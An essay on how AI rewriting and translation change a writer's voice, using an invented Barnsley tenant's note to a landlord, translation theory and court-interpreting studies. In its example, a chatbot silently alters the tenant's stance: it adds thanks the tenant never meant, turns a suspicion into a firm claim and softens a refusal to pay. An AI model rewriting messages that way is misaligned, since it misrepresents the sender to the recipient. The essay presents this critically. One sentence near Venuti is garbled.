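# How AI translation and rewriting change a person's voice, and what faithful representation requires

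## What a voice consists of and what an intermediary can change

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. Hancock, Naaman and Levy proposed this definition in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), when the everyday examples were spelling correction and Gmail's suggested short replies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also polish letters, translate conversations and write whole messages. More than a billion people a month ask Google alone for help with translation, according to Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026).

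People who use such tools often worry that the result misrepresents their *voice*, which *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI help with rethinking one's own troubles, glosses as "the presence of the author's identity in a text". That captures the worry but is too loose to test. An invented example helps to take it apart. A tenant in Barnsley, in the north of England, writes to a landlord:

> Boiler's been off since Tuesday and I'm sick of telling you. That heater you left does bugger all. Little un's coughing and I reckon it's the damp in back bedroom. You're getting nowt off me while it's fixed.

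Before sending it, the tenant pastes the note into a chatbot, asks for something more professional, and gets this:

> Dear Mr Hale, I hope you are well. I am writing to follow up on the boiler, which has been out of order since Tuesday. The heater you kindly provided has been of limited help, and my child has developed a cough owing to the damp in the back bedroom. I would appreciate a repair at your earliest convenience and may have to withhold rent until then. Kind regards

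The boiler, the Tuesday, the cough and the damp all remain, as does some connection between the rent and the repair. These belong to the note's *propositional content*, meaning its claims about the world, which someone could check regardless of who wrote them or how.

The idiom is gone. *Idiom* means a person's characteristic words, phrases and constructions, including dialect. The examples here are *nowt* for nothing, *little un*, *back bedroom* without an article, and *while* in the Yorkshire sense of until. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) uses the linguists' word *idiolect* for much the same thing and includes sentence rhythm and punctuation in it.

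The tenant's *register*, the level and kind of language suited to a situation, has changed from near-speech to that of a business letter. One person commands several registers, and this tenant would presumably write differently to a sister and to a judge. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) defines personal style as individual habit and sets aside variation between situations. By that definition, a new register can leave personal style intact, and the tenant asked for one. But style and register are not fully separate. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) cites the argument that software can tell authors apart because they write in subtly different registers.

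A voice also includes *stance*, the position a speaker takes, with its strength, certainty and feeling. The new version turns the exasperation of *sick of telling you* into a follow-up, and a flat refusal to pay into something the tenant *may have to* do. It also thanks Mr Hale for a heater that the tenant thinks is useless.

### Where manner carries meaning

An AI system can't change everything about a person's voice and keep the content fixed, as the two versions of the note show. The tenant *reckons* that the damp is behind the cough, but in the letter the cough is *owing to* the damp. Removing the hedge turns the tenant's suspicion into a medical assertion that a landlord's solicitor could ask them to support.

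The swear word matters because *bugger all* means none. A system that removes the phrase as rude has to replace the quantity too, and *limited help* is more than none. *Sick of telling you* is a complaint, but it also implies that the tenant has reported the fault several times, whereas *follow up* implies one earlier message at most. The chatbot rendered *while* correctly, but a system that took the word in its standard sense would have changed the message to mean that the tenant was withholding rent only during the repair.

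Real edits go wrong in the same places. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) reproduce a student's conclusion that, since the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready" for them. They asked a model for a grammar edit, which should fix surface errors and leave the content alone. The model removed *perhaps* and reversed the comparison. In its version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion, but America was still not ready.

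Stance causes the most trouble because how certain someone is, and how firmly they commit themselves, are part of both their manner and what they have claimed. Idiom affects content more incidentally, when a dialect word has a different meaning elsewhere. The categories also overlap. Contractions mark register, but van Nuenen points out that "I can't stop crying" and "I cannot stop crying" also differ in immediacy, and so in the narrator's stance towards the crying.

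### From correcting to acting as a delegate

How much of a voice an intermediary can change depends on the task. Correcting grammar leaves the least room for change, but it leaves more when the writer uses dialect. A corrector that takes standard English as its norm will put *the* in front of *back bedroom*, because it can't distinguish a Yorkshire construction from a mistake unless someone has built it to. Polishing allows the system to rewrite whole sentences as long as it keeps the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people ask for many things in this middle range, so they tested separate instructions for making minimal edits, revising generally, completing an unfinished text and expanding existing ideas. Expansion invites the system to add new material.

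If Mr Hale reads only Polish, a translator has to choose every word he sees, but the tenant's text constrains those choices sentence by sentence, and interpreters have codes of conduct about this. Drafting from notes loosens that constraint. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, participants had to supply only thirty characters of detail, and for wedding vows the model then wrote a draft of about 150 words. With so little input, nearly all of the style and some of the content come from the model. The system has the most freedom when it acts as a delegate. It answers Mr Hale's reply by itself, sets a day for the plumber, and perhaps settles for a week's rent off, and the tenant finds out afterwards. What a delegate owes the person it speaks for is a separate question.

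Hancock and colleagues would describe this range with two scales, *magnitude*, the extent of the changes to a message, and *autonomy*, the degree to which the system works without the sender's supervision. The two usually rise together, but not always. A machine composes every word of a suggested reply in Gmail, but the sender picks it, while autocorrect may change only two letters but do so without the sender's approval. Supervision matters a good deal for voice, because a tenant who reads the draft can still restore *I reckon*. The intermediary may also work for the recipient. Mr Hale could have software summarize his tenants' messages, which would rewrite their voices without their having asked for it.

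### Who is speaking

When the tenant sends the polished letter, whose words are they? In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" combines several roles. The *animator* physically produces the utterance, as a body or a "sounding box". The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In casual talk one person fills all these roles, but institutions routinely divide them among several people. *Participation* (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who delivers a statement that a speech writer composed and the head of state answers for. Goffman's own examples include simultaneous translation, where the interpreter openly speaks for someone else, who is often reading out a speech by yet another person.

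The tenant was the animator, author and principal of the first note. The chatbot is the author of the polished letter. The tenant still sends it and so is still more or less the animator, although a phone that speaks a translation aloud would take over that role too. The tenant also remains the principal. If Mr Hale takes *may have to withhold rent* to mean he has a few weeks' grace, he will hold the tenant to that. Goffman observed that a hedge such as "I think" puts some distance between the speaker and the avowal. The chatbot removed that distance when it deleted *I reckon*, so the letter commits the tenant to the claim more firmly than the note did.

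Goffman's author chooses sentiments as well as words, and so did the chatbot when it expressed a feeling the tenant did not have, that the heater was kind. It therefore did more than find words for a position the tenant had already fixed. Treating the chatbot as the author also complicates responsibility. *ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (Larsen, 2024), a Danish article that applies Goffman's scheme to ChatGPT, describes the author as a person or entity that creates the message and is responsible for its content and expression, whereas Goffman attached commitment to the principal. The difference hardly matters with a human ghostwriter, because there are two people to hold to account, but when the author is a chatbot, the landlord can hold only the tenant to account.

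Goffman also held that a principal always speaks in some capacity, and that choosing this capacity partly chooses the listener's. In the blunt note, the sender speaks as someone who knows Mr Hale and addresses him as a man who has let a family down, whereas in the *Dear Mr Hale* version the sender is a customer addressing a service provider with a queue. A change of register that looks like tidying can therefore alter the relationship between sender and recipient.

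### Three ways of measuring a voice

Researchers need something they can compute or collect, and they have mostly used feature counts, learned embeddings and readers' ratings.

Counting is the oldest method. Van Nuenen's study tracks thirteen markers in personal stories before and after AI rewriting, including the share of function words (*the*, *of*, *and*), the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of commas and dashes, and the density of contractions and first-person pronouns. On the tenant's note, such counts would detect some of the change, such as the drop from six contractions to none. They would miss the loss of *nowt* and *bugger all*, which no list of markers includes, and replacing *while* with *until* would not change the share of function words. Counts are also unstable in short texts. Van Nuenen excluded stories under 150 words, and the tenant wrote 38. He uses "voice" as a working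 label for variation across his markers and does not claim that they define it.

Results of this kind usually come as an *effect size*, most often Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average after} - \text{average before}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much values typically vary around their average, so *d* expresses a change in units of ordinary variation. If the original stories average 4 contractions per hundred words and the AI versions average 3, both with a standard deviation of 2, then *d* is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 puts the average rewritten text above about 79 percent of the originals.

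The size of *d* depends on which standard deviation is in the denominator. A *pooled* standard deviation measures how much texts differ from one another, while a *paired* one measures how much the change differs from text to text. If almost every rewrite in the example loses close to one contraction, so that the loss has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the paired *d* for the same data is −2. Van Nuenen uses the pooled version for function-word, vocabulary and punctuation markers and the paired version for contractions, pronouns and emotion words, so ranking one group against the other could mislead.

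Embeddings replace the researcher's list with a learned one. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. To make the arrows reflect style, developers train the model on writing by known authors: training pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart, even where the subject varies. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two arrows,

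$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Baumler and colleagues use a model of this type called LUAR to ask whether a text lies closer to a person's unassisted writing or to a chatbot's. Malik and Awan use it to build a profile of each author from the average of their texts, and then check how often a new text lands nearest to the right profile, before and after an AI rewrite.

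A model that identifies authors may be responding to their style or to their subject matter. Malik and Awan tested which by randomly shuffling the words of each text, which destroys the style but leaves the topic recognizable. LUAR's accuracy at identifying the author fell from 71 percent to about 20 percent. The accuracy of MiniLM, a general-purpose embedding model, fell only from 38.5 percent to 36 percent, so it had been identifying authors almost entirely by subject. LUAR also relies on topic, though less heavily. When each journalist covers a single beat, LUAR can still identify them after a heavy rewrite because the topic remains.

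This matters to a disagreement about whether rewriting preserves a text's content. Van Nuenen reports MiniLM similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and takes this as confirmation that the changes are mainly in form. Abdulhai and colleagues use the same model to compare AI revisions with human revisions of the same essays, and conclude that meaning shifts. Van Nuenen's figures show that the rewrites stay on topic. They are weak evidence that finer details of meaning survive, because a model that is nearly insensitive to word order is poorly suited to detecting a lost *perhaps* or a reversed comparison.

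A style embedding is also limited, because it yields a single number that doesn't show whether idiom, register or stance changed. As Malik and Awan stress, a computer's ability to attribute a text differs from a friend's ability to recognize its writer.

Measuring the effect on readers requires asking them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), readers rated paragraphs on 29 dimensions, including the quality of the writing and the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and demographics. About ten readers judged each paragraph in the main study. The researchers did not tell them who had written it or mention that AI might be involved. This was sensible because suspicion of AI can by itself make a writer seem less trustworthy. Readers can also judge stance, which counts cannot measure, such as whether the tenant sounds angry or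 likely to stop paying.

But ratings cover only what is on the questionnaire, and an average can hide disagreement. If half the readers hear warmth in *nowt* and half hear ignorance, the mean will show neither. The raters also don't know the writer. They can report what sort of person seems to have written the letter to Mr Hale, but only someone like him, who has received the tenant's texts for years, could tell that it doesn't sound like the tenant.

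## What translators and interpreters have held about fidelity

Translators replace every word of a text but promise to convey what its writer said. They have argued for centuries about how much that promise covers, mostly with literature and scripture in mind. Interpreters, who translate speech, face the same question for people beside them whose liberty or health can depend on the wording.

### Moving the reader or moving the writer

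In *On the Different Methods of Translating*, a lecture to the Royal Academy in Berlin in June 1813, Friedrich Schleiermacher said a translator can either leave the writer alone as far as possible and move the reader towards him, or leave the reader alone and move the writer. By the first method, a German version of a Latin book is perfect if its author would have translated it the same way, had he learned German as well as the translator knew Latin. By the second, the version should be the book the author would have written had he been German all along. Schleiermacher thought that a translator who mixed the two methods would probably fail to bring author and reader together at all.

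Schleiermacher preferred bringing the reader to the author over bringing the author to the reader. He held that people can think only within the forms their language gives them, but that an original writer also bends those forms. To understand a Greek author fully, a reader must notice both what the Greek language made possible and what this author did with it. A translation that presents him as a native German hides both. Schleiermacher also thought that trying to show how an author would have written in German was meaningless as well as impossible. To know how Tacitus would have written in German, someone would have to replace everything he had heard and said in Latin since childhood with a German upbringing, while somehow keeping him the same person.

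Schleiermacher, a theologian who translated Plato, acknowledged that a translator who keeps the foreign turn of phrase must sometimes appear "harsh and stiff" in his own language, and that experts may smile at his German. The method also needs a flexible language and readers who already have some taste for foreign works. He confined it to scholarship and the arts, and left business dealings to interpreters, whose work he rated well below translation.

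Yet he opened the lecture by observing that people translate within one language all the time, between dialects, between social classes, and even between two people of the same class but different temperaments. He set these cases aside because he thought feeling was enough to guide people through them. Software now does this kind of translating when it rewrites a tenant's note for a landlord, and it needs rules to do so.

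Pym (1995), in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, objects that Schleiermacher's choice between two movements hides the translator, who belongs to both sides. (*Blendlinge*, children of mixed parentage, is Schleiermacher's disparaging term for the prose a foreignizing translator produces.) Pym also notes that when Schleiermacher gave the lecture, Napoleon's armies had overrun much of Germany, a truce was three weeks old, and Germans associated the method he rejected with the French. Pym adopts Armin Paul Frank's further complaint that the lecture names no features that would show which method a given translation follows.

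A defender can answer that the two poles may still mark the ends of a scale, and Pym grants that most later theorists accept intermediate strategies. But his objection is still a serious one for anyone who treats a voice as having separate parts. A translator might keep the tenant's *I reckon*, which moves the reader toward the writer, and drop the Yorkshire grammar, which moves the writer toward the reader. Schleiermacher would call this a muddle, though it may be sensible.

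### Equal effect and the purpose of the text

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, gave more weight to the reader. In *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964), he distinguished *formal equivalence*, which keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the message, from *dynamic equivalence*, which gives readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the first readers had. His well-known example is Paul's instruction to greet one another with a holy kiss, which the English translator J. B. Phillips changed to a hearty handshake all round. Nida had in mind readers who knew no Greek and had no footnotes. If a greeting was ordinary to its first readers but is bizarre to new ones, a literal translation misleads the new readers about how it originally sounded.

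Schleiermacher had already described and rejected something very similar to Nida's approach, which he called *imitation*. An imitation tries to affect its readers as the original affected its own, and he thought it gave up the identity of the work to do so. Paul asked for a kiss, for example, and a translation that replaces it with a handshake changes his request. The translator also has to guess how the first readers reacted, since nobody can ask them. Nida answered that he wanted the *closest* natural equivalent, which leaves little room for invention. In 1969 he and Charles Taber went further and excluded cultural adaptation from faithful translation, which arguably rules out the handshake.

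The German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer argued that the purpose of the new text, rather than the original, should determine how to translate. Their *skopos* theory, named from the Greek for aim and set out in full in 1984, rests on the idea that translating is an action and that people act for purposes. The translator's first duty is to serve the text's purpose, the second is to make the text make sense to its readers, and the third is to be faithful to the source, to whatever degree the purpose requires. Which version of a contract is faithful therefore depends on its use. A lawyer who wants to know what a foreign contract commits her client to needs a close rendering, clumsy phrases included, while a company that means to sign the contract at home needs one in the local legal form.

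Critics replied that this would permit anything. If a client wanted a misleading translation, the theory as first stated gave the translator no reason to refuse. Christiane Nord, who worked in the same tradition, accepted the criticism and added a duty of *loyalty* to the people involved. Under this duty, a translator may depart from an author's wording for a good purpose but may not contradict the author's intentions, and should tell readers who expect a close translation that they are not getting one.

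Skopos theory fits AI rewriting better than its rivals because a prompt is a commission. It also shows how little detail most prompts contain. The tenant who asked for something "more professional" might have wanted a quick repair, a friendlier landlord, or a record to show a housing officer, and each purpose calls for a different letter. The chatbot wrote one suited to the second purpose without asking which the tenant had in mind.

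### The case against fluency

Antoine Berman, a French translator and theorist, defended Schleiermacher's position in a 1985 essay, "Translation and the Trials of the Foreign". He listed twelve *deforming tendencies*, habits by which translators of fiction distort the original, largely without noticing. Most of them apply to the letter to Mr Hale. *Clarification* states what the original left uncertain, as when a suspicion about damp becomes the stated cause of a cough. *Expansion* lengthens the text, here from 38 words to 69. *Ennoblement* makes the writing more elegant. Berman separately listed the destruction of idioms and of vernacular speech. He argued that good novels contain many kinds of language at once, some of them shapeless or ugly, and that translators who have learned to write well tidy them into one.

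Berman was just as critical of the obvious remedy for lost dialect, which is to substitute a dialect of the target language. Suppose Mr Hale reads only Polish, and a translator puts the tenant's *nowt* into the speech of the Tatra highlands, so that the tenant sounds like a mountain shepherd. Berman held that a vernacular is too closely tied to its place for another to stand in for it, and that the substitution ends up ridiculing the original.

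If a translator may neither standardize a dialect nor replace it with another, it is unclear what the translator should do. Berman conceded that he had written only the negative half of an analysis and that a positive half should follow. Some loss is certain, since Polish has no words that mark a speaker as coming from Barnsley. His defenders can say that a translator who recognizes the tendencies he described can resist the avoidable ones. A Polish translation could still keep short, blunt clauses, an oath and a flat refusal.

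In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti, an American who translates from Italian, turned the same preference into a political argument. He said that British and American publishers and reviewers admire translations that read as though nobody had translated them. He argued that this fluency hides the translator's work and makes foreign writers sound like English ones, so English-speaking readers never have to notice that other people write differently. Venuti wanted translators to *foreignize* by choosing texts that publishers neglect and by using archaisms, slang or unfamiliar syntax to remind readers that they are reading a translation. His distinction between foreignizing and domesticating has stayed in use longer than most competing ones. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) still starts from it and from Schleiermacher.

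But an Italian novelist who writes plain modern Italian does not sound strange in Milan. If the English version has antique words and borrowed syntax, she acquires a strangeness that her own readers never heard, and English readers are likely to attribute it to her. This seems to me to be too quick as a refutation, — 

though only because a fluent version misrepresents her as well, by giving her the manner of an English novelist. Venuti's own reply is that foreignizing never claimed to show what the author is like. It disturbs the habits of the receiving culture, and its worth depends on those habits. As a defence of a literary programme this works, but it concedes the point about the individual. Readers get the benefit of the oddness and the speaker bears the cost. Schleiermacher has a somewhat better answer, since he wanted to reproduce the impression of an educated foreigner reading the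 original, for whom the language always stays foreign. That is an honest aim for Plato. A tenant who sounds like everyone else in the street has less reason to want it.

### The tenant's note under three theories

Schleiermacher counted dialects as different languages in the strict sense, so the note can go into standard English, for a landlord who has never been to Yorkshire. A translator who moves this landlord towards the tenant keeps the dialect and adds only enough to make it intelligible:

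> Boiler's been off since Tuesday and I'm sick of telling you. That heater you left does bugger all. Little one's coughing and I reckon it's the damp in back bedroom. You're getting nowt off me, not a penny, while the day it's fixed.

Nida's dynamic equivalence calls for words as ordinary to this landlord as the tenant's are in Barnsley:

> The boiler's been off since Tuesday and I'm fed up with telling you. That heater you left is bloody useless. My little one's coughing and I reckon it's the damp in the back bedroom. You won't get a penny out of me until it's fixed.

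Under skopos theory the translator first needs a purpose. If the tenant wants a record for a housing officer, the result might be:

> The boiler has not worked since Tuesday, and I have told you so repeatedly. The heater you left is of no use. My child has a cough, which I believe comes from the damp in the back bedroom. I will pay no rent until the boiler is repaired.

The first version keeps most of the idiom but risks making the tenant seem like a local character. In the second, the tenant is angry and ordinary but could come from anywhere. The third drops the idiom and nearly all the feeling. It also has to specify whether *it's fixed* refers to the boiler or the damp, which the note left open, because an official record can't leave that vague.

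All three versions still express the suspicion and the refusal. The theories disagree about idiom and register, but none of them justifies thanking Mr Hale for the heater or turning *nowt* into *may have to withhold rent*. On Nord's account, even a translator trying to keep the peace would need the tenant's agreement before making such changes.

### The interpreter as a conduit

Courts have tended to want interpreters to pass on the message and contribute nothing to it, which researchers call the *conduit* model. For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, first published in 1990, Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing American federal, state and municipal courts and recorded 114 hours of interpreted proceedings, concentrating on Spanish. She found that court staff saw the interpreter as a kind of machine that turns one language into the other.

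There are decent reasons for this model. Jurors are supposed to weigh what the witness says. If the interpreter explains or improves an answer, jurors hear evidence from someone no lawyer can cross-examine. The model also spares interpreters from deciding whom to help, which matters when an interpreter shares a background with the defendant.

Official codes extend this duty from content to manner. The US federal courts' standards for contract interpreters require a rendition that "preserves the level of language used" and forbid altering, omitting or adding anything. The Taiwanese judiciary's 2022 manual requires interpreters to convey style and attitude along with content, to include slang and obscenities, and not to simplify (Tang, 2023, *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions*). Under either set of rules, an interpreter must keep the swearing in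 a phrase like *bugger all*.

An interpreter who only passed words along, as the conduit model describes, could not follow these rules. To interpret a swear word, for example, they have to judge how rude it is and find something about as rude in the other language. Cecilia Wadensjö's *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998) criticises the conduit model more broadly, drawing on recordings of Swedish–Russian conversations in settings such as clinics and police interviews. The interpreters relayed what people said, but they also managed the conversation by stopping speakers who went on too long, asking for repetition and signalling whose turn it was. Wadensjö argues that the participants, including the interpreter, work out meaning between them, whereas the conduit model treats it as complete once the speaker has spoken.

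A judge might defend the model as a rule of conduct that needn't be a good description, since interpreters who can't be perfectly neutral can still refrain from taking sides. That seems right, but a rule against explaining can also cause errors. An opinion column in the Miami Herald describes an asylum seeker who told a judge about an injury from domestic abuse. One interpreter translated a word as "heel" and a later one translated it as "ankle". Mam, the Mayan language they were interpreting, has a single word for both. The judge concluded that the woman was changing her story and ordered her removal. Both translations were defensible, and one sentence of explanation might have prevented the misunderstanding.

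### What interpreters change and what jurors hear

Researchers could measure the effect of such choices because others had already studied how people in court judge different styles of English. In the 1970s William O'Barr and colleagues at Duke University identified a style they called *powerless*, marked by hedges (*I think*, *kind of*), hesitations, intensifiers and very polite forms. They noticed it among witnesses of low social status. In their experiments, listeners found a witness less competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the testimony had these features than when they heard the same testimony without them.

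Berk-Seligson adapted the design for interpreted testimony. Mock jurors heard recordings of a witness testifying in Spanish and an interpreter rendering the answers in English. The versions differed in one feature of the English, such as politeness, formality or hedging. The jurors rated how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness was. Since the factual content of the answers stayed the same, a difference in ratings could be attributed to the interpreter's style.

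The interpreters' changes were small. The Open University's *Remaining impartial*, a teaching text on this research, gives the example of a witness who answers "No" and an interpreter who says "No, sir". Jurors thought better of witnesses whose interpreters added such courtesies. They also rated witnesses higher on all four traits when the interpreter used a very formal register. Added hedges lowered jurors' opinion of witnesses, as did the passive voice, which made witnesses seem less intelligent and trustworthy. Berk-Seligson (2002) concludes in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* that interpreters can change how polite a witness sounds and so change the impression jurors form.

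Tang points out that the result for formality is odd, since in O'Barr's work witnesses who themselves used stilted, hypercorrect English came across as *less* convincing and competent. Perhaps listeners hear such a witness as straining above their usual register, but hear an interpreter's formal English as simply educated. If so, an interpreter can give a witness a social standing that the witness could not have claimed directly.

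Sandra Hale found the same kind of alteration in Australia. Angermeyer (2005) describes Hale's evidence from seventeen hearings in New South Wales in a review of *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*. Interpreters left out many of the witnesses' hedges, pauses and repetitions and added their own hesitations. They also changed the lawyers' speech, almost always dropping the *well* and *now* that prefaced questions and sometimes softening a challenge into a plain question.

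Hale then ran her own experiments. Bilingual listeners judged the original Spanish testimony and its English renditions, while English-speaking law students judged renditions of the same testimony in different styles. Both groups preferred the powerful style. The bilinguals rated witnesses differently in the original and in the interpreter's version, but they rated the two similarly when the interpreter had reproduced the features of the powerless style. This result is the most useful here because it suggests that an interpreter who copies a witness's manner of speaking can also convey the impression the witness makes.

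Who benefits from a smoother rendition depends on who is speaking. In *Well…ah…*, Mendoza and colleagues (2000) had mock jurors hear a prosecution witness testify in English or through a Spanish interpreter. In the interpreted versions, jurors convicted 47 percent of the time when the testimony contained no hedges or hesitations and 34 percent when it did. The effect also varied with the jurors' own dominant language, so the size of the gap would not be the same for every jury. Still, the result shows how an interpreter who tidies up a witness's testimony out of kindness could make the defendant's conviction more likely.

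Tang tested whether an interpreter's way of speaking affects how listeners judge a defendant. Since 2023, six lay judges in Taiwan have sat with three professional judges in serious criminal cases and helped decide the sentence. Tang played two groups of listeners different recordings of a mock trial, one in which the interpreter's speech had many powerless features and one in which it had none. The group that heard the powerless version found the defendant less trustworthy and less convincing, and on average proposed a harsher sentence.

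Tang also interviewed the listeners, and most in both groups were satisfied with the interpreter. Those who heard the smooth version praised its neutrality as suitable for a courtroom, while those who heard the hesitant version praised it for faithfully conveying the defendant's emotion. People who don't understand the original can't tell from the quality of a rendition whether it is faithful.

The court record does not always allow interpreting errors to be checked later. American transcripts of interpreted testimony contain only the English, and Tang notes, following Berk-Seligson, that appeal judges generally reject complaints of bad interpreting for lack of evidence. A court in Taipei refused a request for the recording of a hearing because the applicant had not specified what the transcript left out, although the applicant needed the recording to find that out.

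Time pressure explains some of the smoothing, but probably not all. Tang describes a study by Lee (2011) in which translators working from written text kept more of the witnesses' style than interpreters did, but still departed from it. When Hale gave eleven interpreters answers to translate in writing, they too left out many of the powerless features. *Interpreting impoliteness and over-politeness*, by a team including Binghan Zheng, found that professionals left things out more often than students did when speakers were rude or excessively polite, which suggests that experience may teach interpreters to smooth what speakers say.

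### Whether to copy a style that does harm

Hale concluded that accuracy covers manner as well as content. In her view, the interpreter should reproduce the speaker's intention with the same force, so that a listener perceives the speaker much as someone who knew the source language would. She compared the ideal interpreter to an actor who takes on each speaker's style, register and even grammatical errors.

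Angermeyer, a linguist, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that hesitant or non-standard speech makes people seem less credible because of prejudice, and that a listener's prejudice about a speech style is not evidence of anything. An interpreter who deliberately imitates the style reinforces that prejudice. The imitation is also likely to be bad, because an interpreter would need extraordinary knowledge to recognize, for example, that a nervous witness is overcorrecting his Spanish and then overcorrect English to the same degree. Angermeyer points out that some of the "errors" on Hale's list are regular features of non-standard Spanish. When Lee's translators tried to reproduce a witness's style, they made the incoherent parts more incoherent.

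Hale's side replies that tidying testimony treats witnesses unequally. Nobody tidies the testimony of an English-speaking witness who hedges and stumbles, so an interpreter who does this for other witnesses gives them an advantage. It also leaves jurors judging those witnesses by a way of speaking that isn't their own. And interpreters would have to decide whose speech deserved improving.

Hale is plainly right about hedges, because removing one changes what the witness has sworn to, as it changed the tenant's claim about the damp. Angermeyer has the stronger case on grammar and dialect, because jurors can't correctly infer anything about the witness's Spanish from a deliberate mistake in English. Swearing and formality fall somewhere in between, but the codes require the interpreter to keep both.

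### When an interpreter may step in

Medical interpreters work under a looser rule than court interpreters, since doctor and patient usually want the same outcome and a misunderstanding can injure someone. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association's 2002 standards describe four roles for the interpreter: converting messages, clarifying them, explaining cultural differences that are causing confusion, and, in some circumstances, acting as the patient's advocate, which a court interpreter is not allowed to do.

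In its 2005 standards, the American National Council on Interpreting in Health Care asks medical interpreters to reproduce the speaker's register, style and tone rather than polish what patients say. An interpreter shouldn't replace a doctor's technical term with a simpler explanation, but may ask the doctor to put it more simply. When interpreters intervene, they should speak openly as themselves, so that both sides know whose words they are hearing. An interpreter acting as a cultural broker in this way might tell Mr Hale that *while* means until in Yorkshire, or that the swearing is less hostile than he supposes. The chatbot instead made its adjustments inside the tenant's own sentences, where Mr Hale couldn't notice them.

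Regulators have begun to apply these standards to machines, at first for written text. A 2024 US Department of Health and Human Services rule on discrimination in health care required a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text was critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy was essential, or when the source contained complex, technical or non-literal language. The same rule defined a qualified interpreter partly by the ability to preserve the tone, sentiment and emotional level of what a person says, so a reviewer who checked only the factual details would fall short of that standard.

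## How translation alters a text and hides its author

Even a translator who follows such rules and doesn't want to improve anyone's words leaves marks on a text. Gellerstam (1986), in *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*, called these marks "translationese", the term scholars still use. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, repeat his classic example. English speakers often put an adjective before a noun that adds almost no meaning, such as "thing" in *a silly thing happened*. The natural Swedish is *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened", but translators tend to write *en fånig sak hände*, which copies the English word for word.

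*Translationese* is the sum of such habits, which make translated text differ systematically from text first written in the same language. Gellerstam did not mean the word as an insult. A Swedish novelist could write *en fånig sak* and no editor would object. The construction is more common in translated novels, but readers can't point to any one use of it as the translator's mistake.

### Standardization and interference

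In 1993 Mona Baker, a scholar of translation, proposed that some features turn up in translations whatever the two languages are. Her *universals* included simplification, explicitation and normalization. A translator simplifies by using fewer different words or plainer ones. If Mr Hale read only Polish, his translator might turn both *nowt* and *bugger all* into *nic*, the everyday Polish word for nothing. Explicitation means stating what the original left readers to work out. Where the tenant wrote that there would be no rent until *it* was fixed, the translator might write *the boiler*. Normalization, as Baker used the term, means following the typical patterns of the new language, sometimes to excess. The clipped *Little un's coughing* would become a complete sentence in standard Polish.

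Gideon Toury, an Israeli theorist, proposed two laws of translation in 1995. Under the law of growing standardization, translators replace a writer's unusual choices with conventional ones in the new language, so that a comparison the author invented becomes a familiar saying. Under the law of interference, features of the source text carry over into the translation, as English grammar did in the Swedish translations of novels that Gellerstam studied. Toury framed both as tendencies that depend on circumstances. For instance, he expected more interference when people translate from a prestigious language into a less prestigious one.

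Standardization moves a text towards the habits of its new language, while interference keeps it close to the habits of the old one. Neither conveys much about the author. The Swedish phrase *en fånig sak* shows that the text came from English, but any English speaker might have said *a silly thing*. Interference accidentally gives Schleiermacher's reader a little of the foreign language, but perhaps nothing of the writer.

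### How a classifier recognizes a translation

Readers are not very good at spotting translations. When Tirkkonen-Condit, in *Translationese*, asked people to separate translated texts from originals, they found it hard and relied largely on how many words and forms peculiar to the language each text contained. They took texts with many of these for originals, and were sometimes wrong.

Software does far better with words that readers hardly notice. In *Translationese and Its Dialects*, Koppel and Ordan (2011) used English transcripts of European Parliament speeches, half originally in English and half translated from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish. They split the transcripts into pieces of roughly 2,000 words and counted how often each of 300 function words, such as *the*, *me* and *therefore*, occurred in each piece. They ignored all other words, because a program could use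 a word like *Helsinki* to classify a speech as Finnish without having learned anything about style.

Each piece was now a list of 300 frequencies. Koppel and Ordan gave nine tenths of these lists, labelled as translated or original, to a standard learning method called logistic regression. It finds a weight for every word, so that the formula

$$P(\text{translated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{300}x_{300})}}$$

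fits the labels as well as possible. Here $x_1$ is the frequency of the first word in the piece, $w_1$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. A word with a positive weight raises the probability that the piece is a translation, and a word with a negative weight lowers it. The program calls a piece translated if the probability exceeds one half. The researchers then tested it on the tenth they had held back, and repeated the whole procedure until every piece had served as a test.

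The program was right 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the differences in word frequency behind this result are large. *Therefore* was almost twice as common in the translated speeches as in the originals, and *moreover* more than four times as common, while *he* was less than half as common. *The* was about 12 percent more common. The extra connectives look like explicitation. Explicitation might also explain why pronouns are rarer, if translators wrote *the man* where the speaker said *he*, but Koppel and Ordan admit that they are speculating and that simplification would also fit.

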